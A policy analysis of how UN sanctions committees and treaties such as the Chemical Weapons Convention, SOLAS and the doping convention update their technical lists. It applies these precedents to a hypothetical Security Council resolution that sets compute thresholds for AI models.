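The Council combined a short deadline with this kind of backstop several times in 2016 and 2017, as North Korea's tests became more frequent. In resolution 2371 of 5 August 2017, for example, it told the Committee to designate additional goods and report within 15 days. If the Committee did not act, the Council would "complete action to adjust the measures within seven days" of receiving the report. Rathbone and Jeydel's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375* reprints all three resolutions, which together ordered five lists.

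| Resolution | What the list covers | Deadline | Date of the list | Days after the resolution | Yearly update ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2321, paragraph 7 | Civilian items useful for conventional arms | 15 days | 15 December 2016 | 15 | Yes |
| 2371, paragraph 4 | Additional goods | 15 days | 22 August 2017 | 17 | No |
| 2371, paragraph 5 | More items useful for conventional arms | 30 days | 5 September 2017 | 31 | Yes |
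| 2375, paragraph 4 | Civilian items useful for weapons of mass destruction | 15 days | 29 September 2017 | 18 | Yes |
| 2375, paragraph 5 | More items related to conventional arms | 15 days | 2 October 2017 | 21 | Yes |

The Committee adopted the 2016 list on the last permitted day, according to Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events*. The four lists from 2017 are dated one to six days late, all within the extra week. Those dates come from the UN Security Council's web page *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export*, which does not show whether the Committee or the Council completed the work. A few days may also have passed between decision and publication.

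For a drafter, speed is the best part of this record. The slowest list took a month, and the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by only about 9% in that time.

The Council can act as a useful backstop for the Committee because the two bodies have the same members but different voting rules. An elected member can block a decision in the Committee but be outvoted in the Council, while a permanent member can block it in both. The backstop therefore helps when the Committee works slowly or when elected members object, but not when China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States objects.

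The timing also helped. The Council adopted both 2017 resolutions unanimously, one after two missile launches in July and the other nine days after a nuclear test. Its members had just agreed on the policy, and the Committee only had to work out the details. An AI committee could probably work as fast in the weeks after the resolution, or after an attack with a weapon made using AI. But most changes to a definition of covered AI would be routine and would come up when no government was in a hurry.

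### Why the lists stopped changing

The Council ordered yearly updates of four of the five lists. The first were due between December 2017 and October 2018, but no updates appeared. In November 2025 the newest list on the UN's page was still the one from 2 October 2017, although the updated nuclear lists probably followed later that month.

The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 December 2018 from the Chair of the Security Council* (2018), which covers the Committee's work that year, mentions no update to any technical list and gives no reason for the lack of one. But the Committee met seven times that year, sent 358 letters and other messages, approved 15 requests for humanitarian exemptions and took measures against 30 ships.

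A complete political deadlock is unlikely to be why nobody updated the list of machine parts, because the Committee could still agree on other measures in 2018. Governments began to disagree about how much pressure to keep on North Korea after President Trump met Kim Jong Un in June. In September the United States accused Russia of pressing the Committee's expert panel to change a report that described violations by Russians, and Russia accused the United States of interfering with the panel. A month later the Committee still agreed to act against three more ships.

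Neglect seems more likely for the first year, because the lists had become less important. In resolution 2397 of December 2017, the Council used customs codes to ban the supply to North Korea of all industrial machinery, vehicles, iron, steel and other metals. Listing one machine tool adds little once states may not supply any machine tools. The Council's "catch-all" rule also requires states to stop any item they determine could help North Korea's weapons programmes, even if it is on no list.

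Neither measure would work as well for AI. The Council could ban almost all machinery for one isolated country, but it can't ban almost all software for everyone. A catch-all rule is worth having, and it would resemble the chemical convention's purpose-based ban on misuse. But each state decides for itself when the rule applies, and a government that wanted to protect a local AI company could decide that it never does.

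The Council did deadlock in later years. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a resolution that would have tightened the sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, and the panel closed on 30 April, as Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)* (2024) recounts. That October, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced a monitoring team outside the UN to continue the panel's work. Besides reporting violations, the panel had asked early in 2017 for a separate list of ships with regular updates, and for a notice explaining which minerals the import ban covered. With the panel gone, nobody inside the UN has the job of telling the Committee that a list is out of date.

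The drafting of the 2016 and 2017 resolutions also contributed. The Council promised to complete the first version of each list if the Committee failed to, but it made no such promise about the yearly updates. If the Committee missed an update, the old list stayed in force.

A backstop for the yearly updates might not have been enough. The Council had tried one in resolution 2094 of March 2013, which ordered the Committee to review the nuclear and missile lists within twelve months and every year afterwards. If a review was late, the Council undertook to finish it itself within another thirty days. A new missile list appeared on 8 April 2014, 13 months after the resolution, so the first review was roughly on time. The yearly cycle then lapsed despite the backstop. The UN's page shows no newer missile list, and its next nuclear lists are from November 2016. The backstop depended on the Council's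 members wanting to act, and the same governments had already let the Committee's deadline pass.

As with technical standards, an automatic backstop would be better. For AI, the Council could decide in advance that the latest recommendation of a named technical body enters the annex in any year when the Committee has not completed a review by 1 March. Members who disliked the recommendation would then have a reason to attend and agree on an alternative. The permanent members might refuse the clause, however, because they would be giving up some control.

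Even the North Korean lists are out of date. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its schedules, and the UN has issued no new list for North Korea since. The same gap would be untenable for AI, because an annex last revised in October 2017 would predate the first GPT model.

### The Iraq list, which the Council amended itself

The Council also kept a technical list for Iraq, and it changed that one by resolution. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council banned nearly all trade with it. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision and spend the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. A committee of the Council's members had to approve many of the contracts by consensus. Any member could put a contract on hold, and the United States placed most of the holds. By spring 2002, holds were blocking contracts worth about $5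 billion.

On 14 May 2002, in resolution 1409, the Council reversed the default. States could now sell Iraq any civilian goods that were not on a Goods Review List, which ran to more than 300 pages. UN weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked each contract for listed items. Only contracts that included listed items went to the committee.

The United States soon wanted to expand the list. In early December 2002 the Council gave itself thirty days to consider changes, and on 30 December it adopted them in resolution 1454, by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The new entries included atropine above certain limits, because it is both an ordinary medicine and an antidote to nerve gas that soldiers carry.

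By then the list was 230 days old, long enough for the compute needed for a given AI capability to halve. That is slower than the updates to the North Korean lists in 2017, but much faster than never updating the list. A vote in the Council also has an advantage over consensus in a committee. As an elected member, Syria had no veto and could not have blocked the changes by voting against them, but its objection alone would have blocked them in a committee that worked by consensus.

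The list was amended only once before the Council ended most of the sanctions in May 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, so the record is limited. But the division of work is worth copying. Diplomats decided what was on the list, while inspectors decided whether a particular pump or truck matched it. An AI committee could likewise set the criteria and leave evaluators to decide which models meet them. A hold could then delay a change to the criteria but could not protect an individual model.

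The other feature is whether items need approval by default. Before 2002, much of what Iraq wanted to buy did, and the backlog grew to billions of dollars. If new AI models also had to wait for fifteen governments to clear them by consensus, any one of those governments could use a hold to keep a foreign competitor's product off the market.

### Adding a category or adding a name

The 1718 Committee keeps technical lists, which describe categories of goods, and a sanctions list, which names people and companies. It has had more success with the sanctions list. By the end of 2018, the technical lists had been frozen for more than a year, while the sanctions list contained 80 people and 75 companies or other bodies. The Committee had added 22 of those names in March 2018.

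However, figures in the UN Security Council's *Sanctions List Materials* and the 2018 fact sheet from Security Council Report imply that the Council chose 116 of the 155 names in its own resolutions and the Committee chose the other 39. When the Council adopted resolutions 2371 and 2375, the new names went on the list the same day because the members had agreed on them during the negotiations. The Committee received no proposals for names in its first three months and added none until 2009.

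Names are easier to add than categories because they affect fewer people. If the Committee names a trading company in Pyongyang, states have to freeze its assets, but few others are affected. If it lists a type of valve, every manufacturer of that valve has to check its customers, and some harmless use nobody thought of may become illegal. Governments therefore need engineers to review a new category, but they mainly need evidence about one company to add a name.

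For AI, a new category might be "models trained mainly on viral sequences with more than 10^23 FLOP". It would apply to all current and future developers worldwide, and each state would need a way to find them. A new name might be a single company's model. States could act on it immediately, but the entry would become outdated once someone released a successor or a renamed copy.

The Committee's work on ships shows that a listing stays useful for longer if it includes a permanent identifier. Owners often repaint and rename a ship to avoid sanctions, but its seven-digit International Maritime Organization number stays the same for as long as the ship exists. AI models have no similar identifier, and a model file's digital fingerprint changes if anyone changes a single weight. Companies do have registration numbers, so listing a developer would work for longer than listing a model, but the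 developer would then have a strong claim to a hearing.

The main weakness of listing names is that a government on the Council can block the listing of its own companies. This was not a problem with North Korea, which has no seat. But most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and both countries have seats. An AI committee would therefore name only developers whose governments had no seat or did not object, such as a criminal group or a small firm in a country without powerful allies. It would be close to impossible to restrict the best-known models this way.

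A category can cover both sides' companies equally, which gives Washington and Beijing some reason to accept it. But either could propose a category that fits only the other's companies. If a Chinese company had the only public model above some size, an American proposal to cover "public models above that size" would amount to naming that company. The evaluators should try a proposed category on existing models before the vote, as they would a new test protocol.

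### Who gains from a veto

Under consensus, any member can block additions to the annex, which helps governments that want fewer controls. If a small model turned out to be able to guide someone through making a pathogen, the government of the country where the model was developed could keep it off the annex. Any member can also block removals, which helps governments that want more controls, or want them for a competitor. If the annex covered a harmless translation model from China, the United States could keep it there, and China could do the same with an American model.

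The 1718 Committee has removed entries from its list when nobody objected. It took off five ships in December 2016, after measures that satisfied its members that a sanctioned shipping company no longer controlled the ships, and nine more in 2017 at the request of a member state. A listed person or company can also apply directly for removal. If a removal is disputed, the entry stays on the list.

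The first version of the annex matters a great deal, because members can veto both additions and removals, and any later dispute leaves the annex unchanged. This is a particular problem for a definition of AI. A compute threshold comes to cover some systems it shouldn't and miss others it should cover, so the annex would need additions and removals at the same time. A government could block one to get the other. That might produce sensible bargains, such as exempting translation models in exchange for covering protein-design models, or it might produce no agreement.

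A drafter worried mainly about outdated entries could make each one expire after two years unless the Committee renewed it. Harmless models would then drop out of the annex automatically, so no government could veto their removal. But one government could also end the controls on a dangerous model by refusing to renew its entry.

The Security Council has already tried both arrangements with North Korea. The sanctions have no end date, but the Council had to renew the expert panel's mandate regularly. Russia vetoed a renewal, and the panel was gone within weeks. The sanctions remained binding, and *Non-proliferation/Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (UN Security Council, 2025), the record of a May 2025 meeting, shows that the Committee was still overseeing them a year later. For dangerous AI, entries without an end date are the safer choice, and the mandate of the evaluators who advise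 the Committee should have no end date either. Harmless models could be made easier to remove in another way, by letting an entry lapse only when the evaluators have tested the model and found that it gives no material help with a weapon.

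## Letting all parties amend an annex by vote or by silence

In a committee that works by consensus, one government can block any change to the annex. Several treaties avoid this by letting all their parties amend the technical lists, either by vote or by tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

Governments are slow to answer letters from international organisations, so a treaty that counts silence as refusal may never be updated. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The parties adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. In 1974 governments rewrote the treaty so that silence counts as acceptance, and amendments have entered into force regularly since.

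### How the Chemical Weapons Convention changes its lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for an AI resolution, because it deals with weapons, has 193 parties and lets none of them opt out of a change to its lists. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV*, changing the main text is very hard. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment at a special conference, a single vote against defeats it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Annex changes of "an administrative or technical nature" follow an easier procedure:

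1. Any party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the consequences and report them to all parties.
3. The Executive Council, made up of 41 of the parties, has 90 days from the proposal to recommend adopting or rejecting it.
4. The parties have another 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
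5. If any party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference.
6. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the conference chooses another period.

If the Council takes its full 90 days and nobody objects, a change becomes binding about 360 days after the proposal. The compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about threefold in that time, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated.

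A single objection obstructs a proposal much less here than a hold does in the Security Council's committee on North Korea. It sends the proposal to a meeting of all the parties, who try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can adopt it after a day's delay with two-thirds of the votes cast.

Article XV of the convention also puts all changes to the list of chemicals under the easier procedure, so that a government that dislikes a new entry cannot insist on the harder one by claiming that the entry is political. An AI resolution should do the same for its annex, because somebody will argue, with some justification, that moving a compute threshold is a political decision.

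### Adding the Novichok nerve agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the convention's schedules did not mention them. In March 2018 attackers used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The convention's general ban made the attack illegal, but the schedules did not yet require anyone to declare these agents to inspectors.

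Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding some of them that October. Most of the dates below come from the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019).

| Date | Step | Days since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States make a joint proposal | 0 |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia makes its own proposals | 45 |
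| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Executive Council declines to recommend Russia's proposals | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Objections to both recommendations | 175 |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia modifies its proposals | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | The parties adopt both sets of changes | 407 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes bind all parties | 600 |

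The Executive Council approved the joint proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision, according to the Arms Control Association. On 29 January, the last day allowed, the OPCW's technical staff reported that four of the five additions Russia wanted met its guidelines but that the fifth might not. Russia refused to drop the fifth, and the Council rejected its proposals.

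Russia then objected to the joint proposal. Sanders-Zakre reports in *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* that the Russian foreign ministry called the text "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and suggested considering both sets of changes as a package. The British ambassador called the objection a cynical attempt to undermine the OPCW.

In September Russia dropped the disputed group of chemicals. McLeish, in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, says this made it possible for many states to support both sets. The parties adopted them together in a few seconds, with one fall of the gavel, according to CBW Events, an observer's record of the meeting. This was the first change to Schedule 1, the list of the most dangerous chemicals, since the convention entered into force in 1997. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019)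 confirmed that no state had to ratify the changes, and a later OPCW notice (2019) said they would take effect on 7 June 2020.

In those 600 days, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about sixfold. Counting from the Salisbury attack, the delay was 826 days, and the compute needed would fall about twelvefold.

Without an objection, the joint proposal could have become binding on about 11 October 2019, so the objection delayed it by roughly eight months. Much of the delay arose because the parties normally meet once a year, in November, and an objection made in April was not considered until they met more than seven months later. An AI resolution could require a written vote within 30 days of the deadline for objections. Under that rule, the joint proposal would have become binding in November 2019.

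The wait gave the two sides time to make a deal. The joint proposal might well have passed without one, because later that week the parties adopted the OPCW's budget over Russian opposition by 106 votes to 19, when 84 votes would have been enough. But a vote would have bound Russia to a list it was still calling unscientific. The deal produced a longer list that Russia had helped write, and a government is presumably more willing to enforce entries it has agreed to. That was probably worth an eight-month wait for chemicals that were already illegal as weapons, but it probably wouldn't be for a compute threshold.

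The new entries include families of related chemicals as well as individual ones, so a chemist can't escape the list by slightly altering a listed agent. An AI annex that names a dangerous model could likewise cover any model derived from it, including renamed and retrained copies.

### Drugs, ships and sport

Other treaties update their lists in quite different ways.

| Treaty | Who proposes | Who assesses the science | What a change needs | Opt-out | Usual time |
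|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Any party | OPCW staff | No objection, or two-thirds of the parties voting | No | 12 months if unopposed; 20 for Novichok |
| Narcotic drugs, 1961 | Any party or the World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO experts | A majority of the UN drugs commission's members voting | No | About 6 months from the experts' meeting |
| Psychotropic drugs, 1971 | Any party or the WHO | WHO experts | Two-thirds of all the commission's members | Partial | About 12 months from the experts' meeting |
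| Safety at sea (SOLAS), 1974 | Any party | Committees of government experts | Two-thirds of the parties voting, then objections from no more than a third | Yes | 2 years or more |
| Doping in sport, 2005 | World Anti-Doping Agency | The agency's experts | Objections from fewer than two-thirds of the parties | Yes | About 3 months |

For drugs, WHO experts usually meet in the autumn, and the 53 governments on the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs vote the following March. A decision under the 1961 convention binds each party when that party receives the notice. A decision under the 1971 convention, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, takes full effect 180 days later. A party that disagrees can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision.

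The 1971 convention also sensibly divides the work between the WHO, whose assessment is decisive on medical and scientific matters, and the commission, which can take economic, social and legal factors into account. In 2015, for example, the commission considered a Chinese proposal to control ketamine, which some people take as a party drug. The WHO advised against it because surgeons in poor countries rely on ketamine as an anaesthetic, and the commission put off a decision. AI evaluators could likewise point out that a proposed entry would cover software a hospital depends on.

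Amending by vote can be slow when the subject is controversial. In January 2019 the WHO recommended removing cannabis from the 1961 convention's strictest schedule. The commission postponed the vote more than once and approved the change in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25. In about 22 months, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall more than sevenfold.

Shipping has the slowest procedure. A proposal to amend the technical rules in SOLAS must circulate for at least six months before a vote. The parties then have at least a year to object, normally two, and an accepted amendment enters into force six months later. The process takes at least two years, in which the compute needed would fall ninefold. Urgency doesn't speed this up much. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance for new security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules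 in December 2002, but these did not apply until July 2004.

That pace suits ships, which take years to build and last for decades. Under SOLAS, an amendment also fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. This gives the countries with the largest fleets extra power to block a change. An AI version might count computing power instead of tonnage, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. China would be unlikely to accept a rule that let the United States alone veto any amendment.

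The anti-doping convention is by far the fastest to amend, mostly because governments have to do so little. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a private foundation that governments and sports bodies fund jointly, revises its list of banned substances every year. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, sends the new list to the convention's parties. They have 45 days to object, and the list passes unless two-thirds of them do. The new list enters into force 45 days after UNESCO announces the result. Scoop's *New UN-Backed Convention Against Doping In Sport Adopted Unanimously* described this in 2005 as a way to submit the list to states quickly.

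With around 190 parties, about 127 would have to object within six weeks to stop a list, which is practically impossible, so WADA in effect writes the annex. The yearly date also keeps updates regular, unlike the undated promises to update in the EU's AI Act. For instance, Global Affairs Canada's *Amendments to Annex I of the International Convention against Doping in Sport* (2020) lists one such amendment as both adopted and in force on 1 January 2020. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of only 1.3 in three months.

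Governments accept this partly because the subject is sport, yet the United States still withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA after a dispute over how the agency handled positive tests by Chinese swimmers. A private foundation that decided which American and Chinese AI models counted as dangerous would face much worse disputes.

WADA's list also goes out of date more slowly than most, because many of its sections cover substances with a similar structure or effect to those they name. Sports bodies already used such wording in 2003, when investigators discovered THG, a steroid designed to evade drug tests. Although no list named THG, British athletics officials banned the sprinter Dwain Chambers for two years for taking it, because it was related to a steroid that was on the list.

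### What an opt-out does to a weapons rule

An opt-out lets a state remain under the old rule when others accept a new one. This protects consent, because a parliament that approved a treaty in 2005 never agreed to whatever experts might add in 2030. It also makes it easier for governments to accept fast procedures, such as treating silence as agreement or letting an outside body write the list, because each government can refuse the result.

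Parties sometimes reject amendments. In July 2025 the United States rejected changes to the International Health Regulations, the WHO's rules on disease outbreaks. Most other countries accepted the changes by not objecting.

How much harm an opt-out does depends on how easily other states can protect themselves. A ship whose government rejects a safety rule still has to enter foreign ports, where inspectors can detain it if it is dangerous. An athlete whose country rejects a new doping list still has to follow the rules of the competition. AI model weights, however, can cross borders without inspection. If 190 states adopted a lower compute threshold and three opted out, a developer in one of the three could legally publish a model that was restricted everywhere else, and anyone in the other 190 could download it. One such country would be enough for terrorists and smugglers, and a company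 with a dangerous model would have a reason to move there.

The 1971 drugs convention compromises by letting a party decline to apply a new listing in full only if it gives written notice of exceptional circumstances and explains its reasons. Even then, it must keep some minimum controls, including licences for manufacturers and traders. This leaves a smaller gap in coverage than a complete opt-out would, and other governments know which countries are not applying the listing in full.

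A Chapter VII resolution does not normally let states opt out. Each state consented to the Security Council's binding decisions when it joined the UN, and it can't withdraw that consent for a particular decision. The Council can write exceptions into a resolution, but a general right to opt out would make the binding duty voluntary. It would also defeat the main reason for using the Council, which is to leave non-state actors no safe country to work from.

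The drafter could offer extra time instead. A state that can't apply a new entry by the deadline might get up to 180 more days if it gives reasons, publishes its request and makes sure developers keep the affected models secure in the meantime. This would help a small country with few officials without giving anyone a permanent exemption.

The silent procedure would work without opt-outs, as it does in the chemical convention. A resolution could provide that each proposed change goes to all 193 UN members and is accepted unless a third of them, 65 states, object within 45 days. If that many did object, the Council would vote on the change. This would give states outside the Council a real say, which they lack when the Council adopts an export control list. The permanent members would want an additional safeguard, since a government with few allies on an issue would find it hard to gather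 65 objections.

### Draft AI agreements with adjustable thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a draft treaty that addresses the same updating problem by letting a technical body change the compute thresholds. The treaty's aim goes far beyond preventing weapons misuse. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, so the draft aims to stop anyone building it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

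The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of a finished model. A Coalition Technical Body tests new models to check whether these thresholds still make sense, and it can change them. The United States and China, initially the only members of the Executive Council above it, can each veto a change. Changes to the agreement's articles require both countries to agree, while other parties can only make recommendations.

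In urgent cases, the technical body's Director-General can change a threshold immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also explains. None of the older treaties discussed here allows a change that fast. But if either country refuses approval, the old threshold returns, so a developer could wait a month.

The draft is less clear about ordinary changes. In Article III the technical body "proposes" them, while in Article IV it "may modify these thresholds", subject to a veto with no deadline. If silence from the United States and China counts as acceptance, the thresholds will stay current even when neither government is paying attention. If each change needs their active approval, it could wait indefinitely, as the yearly updates to the North Korean lists did. A drafter who borrows this arrangement should say which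 rule applies and set a deadline for vetoes.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft, published on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has very different voting rules. Its Executive Council has fifteen members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they can't reach consensus on a threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Since ten members are enough for a meeting, six governments could change the limit for everyone, over the objections of both the United States and China. That would keep the thresholds up to date, but it is hard to imagine either country signing such a treaty.

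Scher and colleagues' draft also tries to keep the definition from going out of date so quickly by restricting research into training methods that would greatly reduce the compute a powerful model needs. They admit that some progress may continue anyway, so the technical body keeps testing. A resolution about weapons misuse could hardly justify restricting so much ordinary computer science.

Starting with a low threshold is easier to copy. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about four years. A drafter who expects the updating procedure to fail could build in several years of margin by setting the threshold low, but the definition would then immediately cover many harmless models.

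The thirty-day emergency power would also be worth adopting, with a change to when it expires. The resolution could let the head of the evaluators lower a threshold immediately and keep the change in force until the Security Council had voted on it. Any permanent member could still veto the change, but only in public, and delay alone would not take a dangerous model off the list.

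## Keeping the delegation lawful and accountable

Export control lists, technical standards and amendable annexes would all let someone other than the Security Council change a rule that binds 193 states. Some governments deny that the Council has the power to make general rules. Even if it does, it might not be allowed to delegate that power to a committee, a group of exporting countries or a private standards body.

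### Whether the Council may make general laws

In the 1990s the UN Security Council set up war crimes tribunals and governed territories, but Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, argues that each of these steps concerned a particular conflict and place. That changed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In resolution 1373, adopted that month, the Council ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money.

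In *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás*, the Hungarian translation of an article on the UN Security Council as a world legislature, Talmon (2005) compares two of the Council's orders to freeze money. The order in resolution 1390 applied to Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida, the Taliban and their associates. The order in resolution 1373 used much the same words but applied to anyone who commits terrorist acts. Talmon calls the second kind legislation because it is general, covers an unlimited number of cases and usually has no end date. A resolution on covered AI would fit his definition.

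Governments hardly objected at first to the Security Council making law. Talmon found that none of the 37 states that spoke about resolution 1373 in a January 2002 debate did so, although parts of the resolution nearly copied a treaty not yet in force. The objections came with resolution 1540. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak when the Council debated the draft, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). Pakistan asked whether the Council had any right to prescribe laws to member states, and said that closed groups' lists could not be imposed automatically on countries outside those groups. Algeria said the Charter gives the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted this resolution as an exception. India feared for the balance of power between the Council and the General Assembly, according to the United Nations summary of the debate.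 In *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, Danesh-Yazdi objected on Iran's behalf to a "global legislature" that imposed duties "in a non-participatory fashion".

Britain replied that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that nobody knew how long treaty talks would take or whether they would succeed. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought the world couldn't wait years for one. Switzerland accepted lawmaking by the Council only in exceptional and urgent cases, and wanted states to treat the new duties as provisional. Pakistan voted for the resolution after the sponsors had revised it three times, but still said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the UN Security Council record of the vote.

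The replies depend on urgency, so they would support a first AI resolution after an attack or a near miss. But a committee that adjusts a compute threshold in the resolution's fifth year is usually doing routine work, which states normally do by treaty. A government could therefore accept the resolution and, without contradicting itself, object to the way others amend it.

Scholars disagree too. Paul Szasz, a former UN legal official, welcomed resolution 1373 in 2002 and thought this kind of lawmaking could do a lot of good if the Council used it prudently. Matthew Happold argued a year later that the Council may use its Chapter VII powers only against specific threats.

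Talmon mostly sides with Szasz. He argues that states did consent, because they agreed under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. He answers the complaint that fifteen governments don't represent the world by arguing that the same fifteen can authorise a war, which needs at least as much democratic support as a rule on terrorist financing. He also argues that if the Council can order states to freeze the money of each person who commits a specific terrorist act, it can order them to freeze the money of everyone who commits such acts.

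That last argument overlooks how particular and general orders differ. Officials can count the targets of a particular order, and the order normally ends with the crisis. A general order covers people nobody has thought of yet, which is why Talmon calls it legislation. But he accepts limits on this power, including a requirement that the duty have a genuine link to international peace. The Council could regulate payments connected with terrorism but not banking in general. By the same reasoning, it could order controls on AI models that help someone make a nerve agent, but it couldn't set worldwide copyright rules for AI.

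Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, finds nothing in Article 39 that confines the Council to specific situations. Article 41 lists measures short of force, such as interrupting trade, but only as examples. He therefore concludes that resolution 1540 was not manifestly beyond the Council's powers. He also notes a possible objection, that Articles 11 and 26 allow UN bodies only to recommend limits on states' armaments. A drafter can mostly avoid this objection by aiming the AI duties at non-state actors and not restricting what governments' own forces may use.

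Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, denies that the Council has acquired a power to legislate and says it has largely refrained from legislating over the past decade. The duty to collect airline passenger data, from December 2017, looks like an exception. Wang still treats the existing resolutions as binding. An AI resolution would therefore probably be lawful if it were limited to weapons, but its sponsors would still have to persuade governments. As Ahlström points out, states show that they accept a resolution of doubtful legality mainly by carrying it out.

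### Passing the power on

Under Article 24 of the UN Charter, the UN's members give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Council is in that sense their agent, and under an old legal maxim an agent may not delegate its task. Article 29 relaxes this rule by letting the Council set up any subsidiary organs it needs.

The leading decision on such organs concerns Duško Tadić, the first person to stand trial before the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, who challenged the Council's power to create it. One difficulty was that the Council isn't a court, so it was hard to see how it could give judicial power to anyone else. In October 1995 the tribunal's appeals judges held that the Council had not delegated its own functions. It had created a court as a means of restoring peace, and Article 41 left the choice of means to the Council.

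This is of limited help to someone drafting an AI law. The judges were ruling on the legality of their own court. A court applying existing law to one defendant is also quite different from a committee changing the law for everyone. And because the judges denied that the Council had delegated anything, they didn't have to say how much it may delegate.

Danesh Sarooshi tried to answer that in a 1999 book on how the Council delegates its Chapter VII powers. In outline, he argues that the Council must have the power itself, delegate it expressly and within clear limits, and keep overall authority and control, so that it can supervise the delegate and take the power back. It cannot delegate the basic judgement under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. Sarooshi wrote mainly about peacekeepers, tribunals and military coalitions, so his conditions fit a technical annex only loosely. But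 the European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2007, when it asked whether the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the NATO-led force in Kosovo and found that it had.

An AI annex can meet these conditions if the resolution itself names the threat of non-state actors using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and the committee decides only which models could help them do so. If the committee could also add models that write propaganda, it would be deciding for itself what threatens the peace.

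The safest delegate is a committee of the Council's own members, because it is plainly a subsidiary organ under Article 29. The Council has also done this before. In 2006, it let the North Korea committee specify further banned goods.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, is an outside body of governments, and the Council can't give it instructions or change its rules. If the Council approves each new version of the group's list, it delegates nothing, because the group only supplies a draft. Letting new versions bind automatically fits Sarooshi's conditions badly, because it gives the group a power that the Council can cancel but can't supervise.

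Delegating to a private standards body is even harder to justify, because the Charter doesn't provide for one and its members might not be governments. The Council has given private firms narrower jobs, as in 2003, when it required independent accountants to audit a fund for Iraq's oil revenue. Counting a developer's compute is similar work, but setting the threshold is a broader task.

### The case against unaccountable lawmaking

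A lawful update can still be unfair to the people who have to obey it. The objection goes roughly like this:

1. States and developers must obey an update that they never agreed to.
2. They had no part in writing it.
3. Nobody has to give them reasons.
4. They have no court that can strike it down.
5. Nobody should have to obey rules of this kind.

None of the first four points is decisive alone, but together they are much more serious. Although people obey many laws they voted against, they could at least vote on those laws, read the debate and sue. The four points apply to some updating procedures more than others.

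| Route | Agreement to each update | Who takes part | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control lists | None, if new versions bind automatically | Between 35 and 48 states | The groups publish the lists but debate in private |
| Technical standards | None, if new editions bind automatically | National standards bodies and their experts | Experts discuss comments mostly among themselves |
| Council committee | Indirect, through the UN Charter | 15 states | Up to the committee |
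| Amendment by all parties | By vote or silence | All parties | Usually some debate, and sometimes a published scientific assessment |

Talmon's reply about consent works for the committee but not for an automatically updated list. When states joined the UN, they agreed to obey the Council, but it is a stretch to say they also agreed to obey the Australia Group. Like companies under any law, developers do not consent themselves, and their governments are supposed to represent them.

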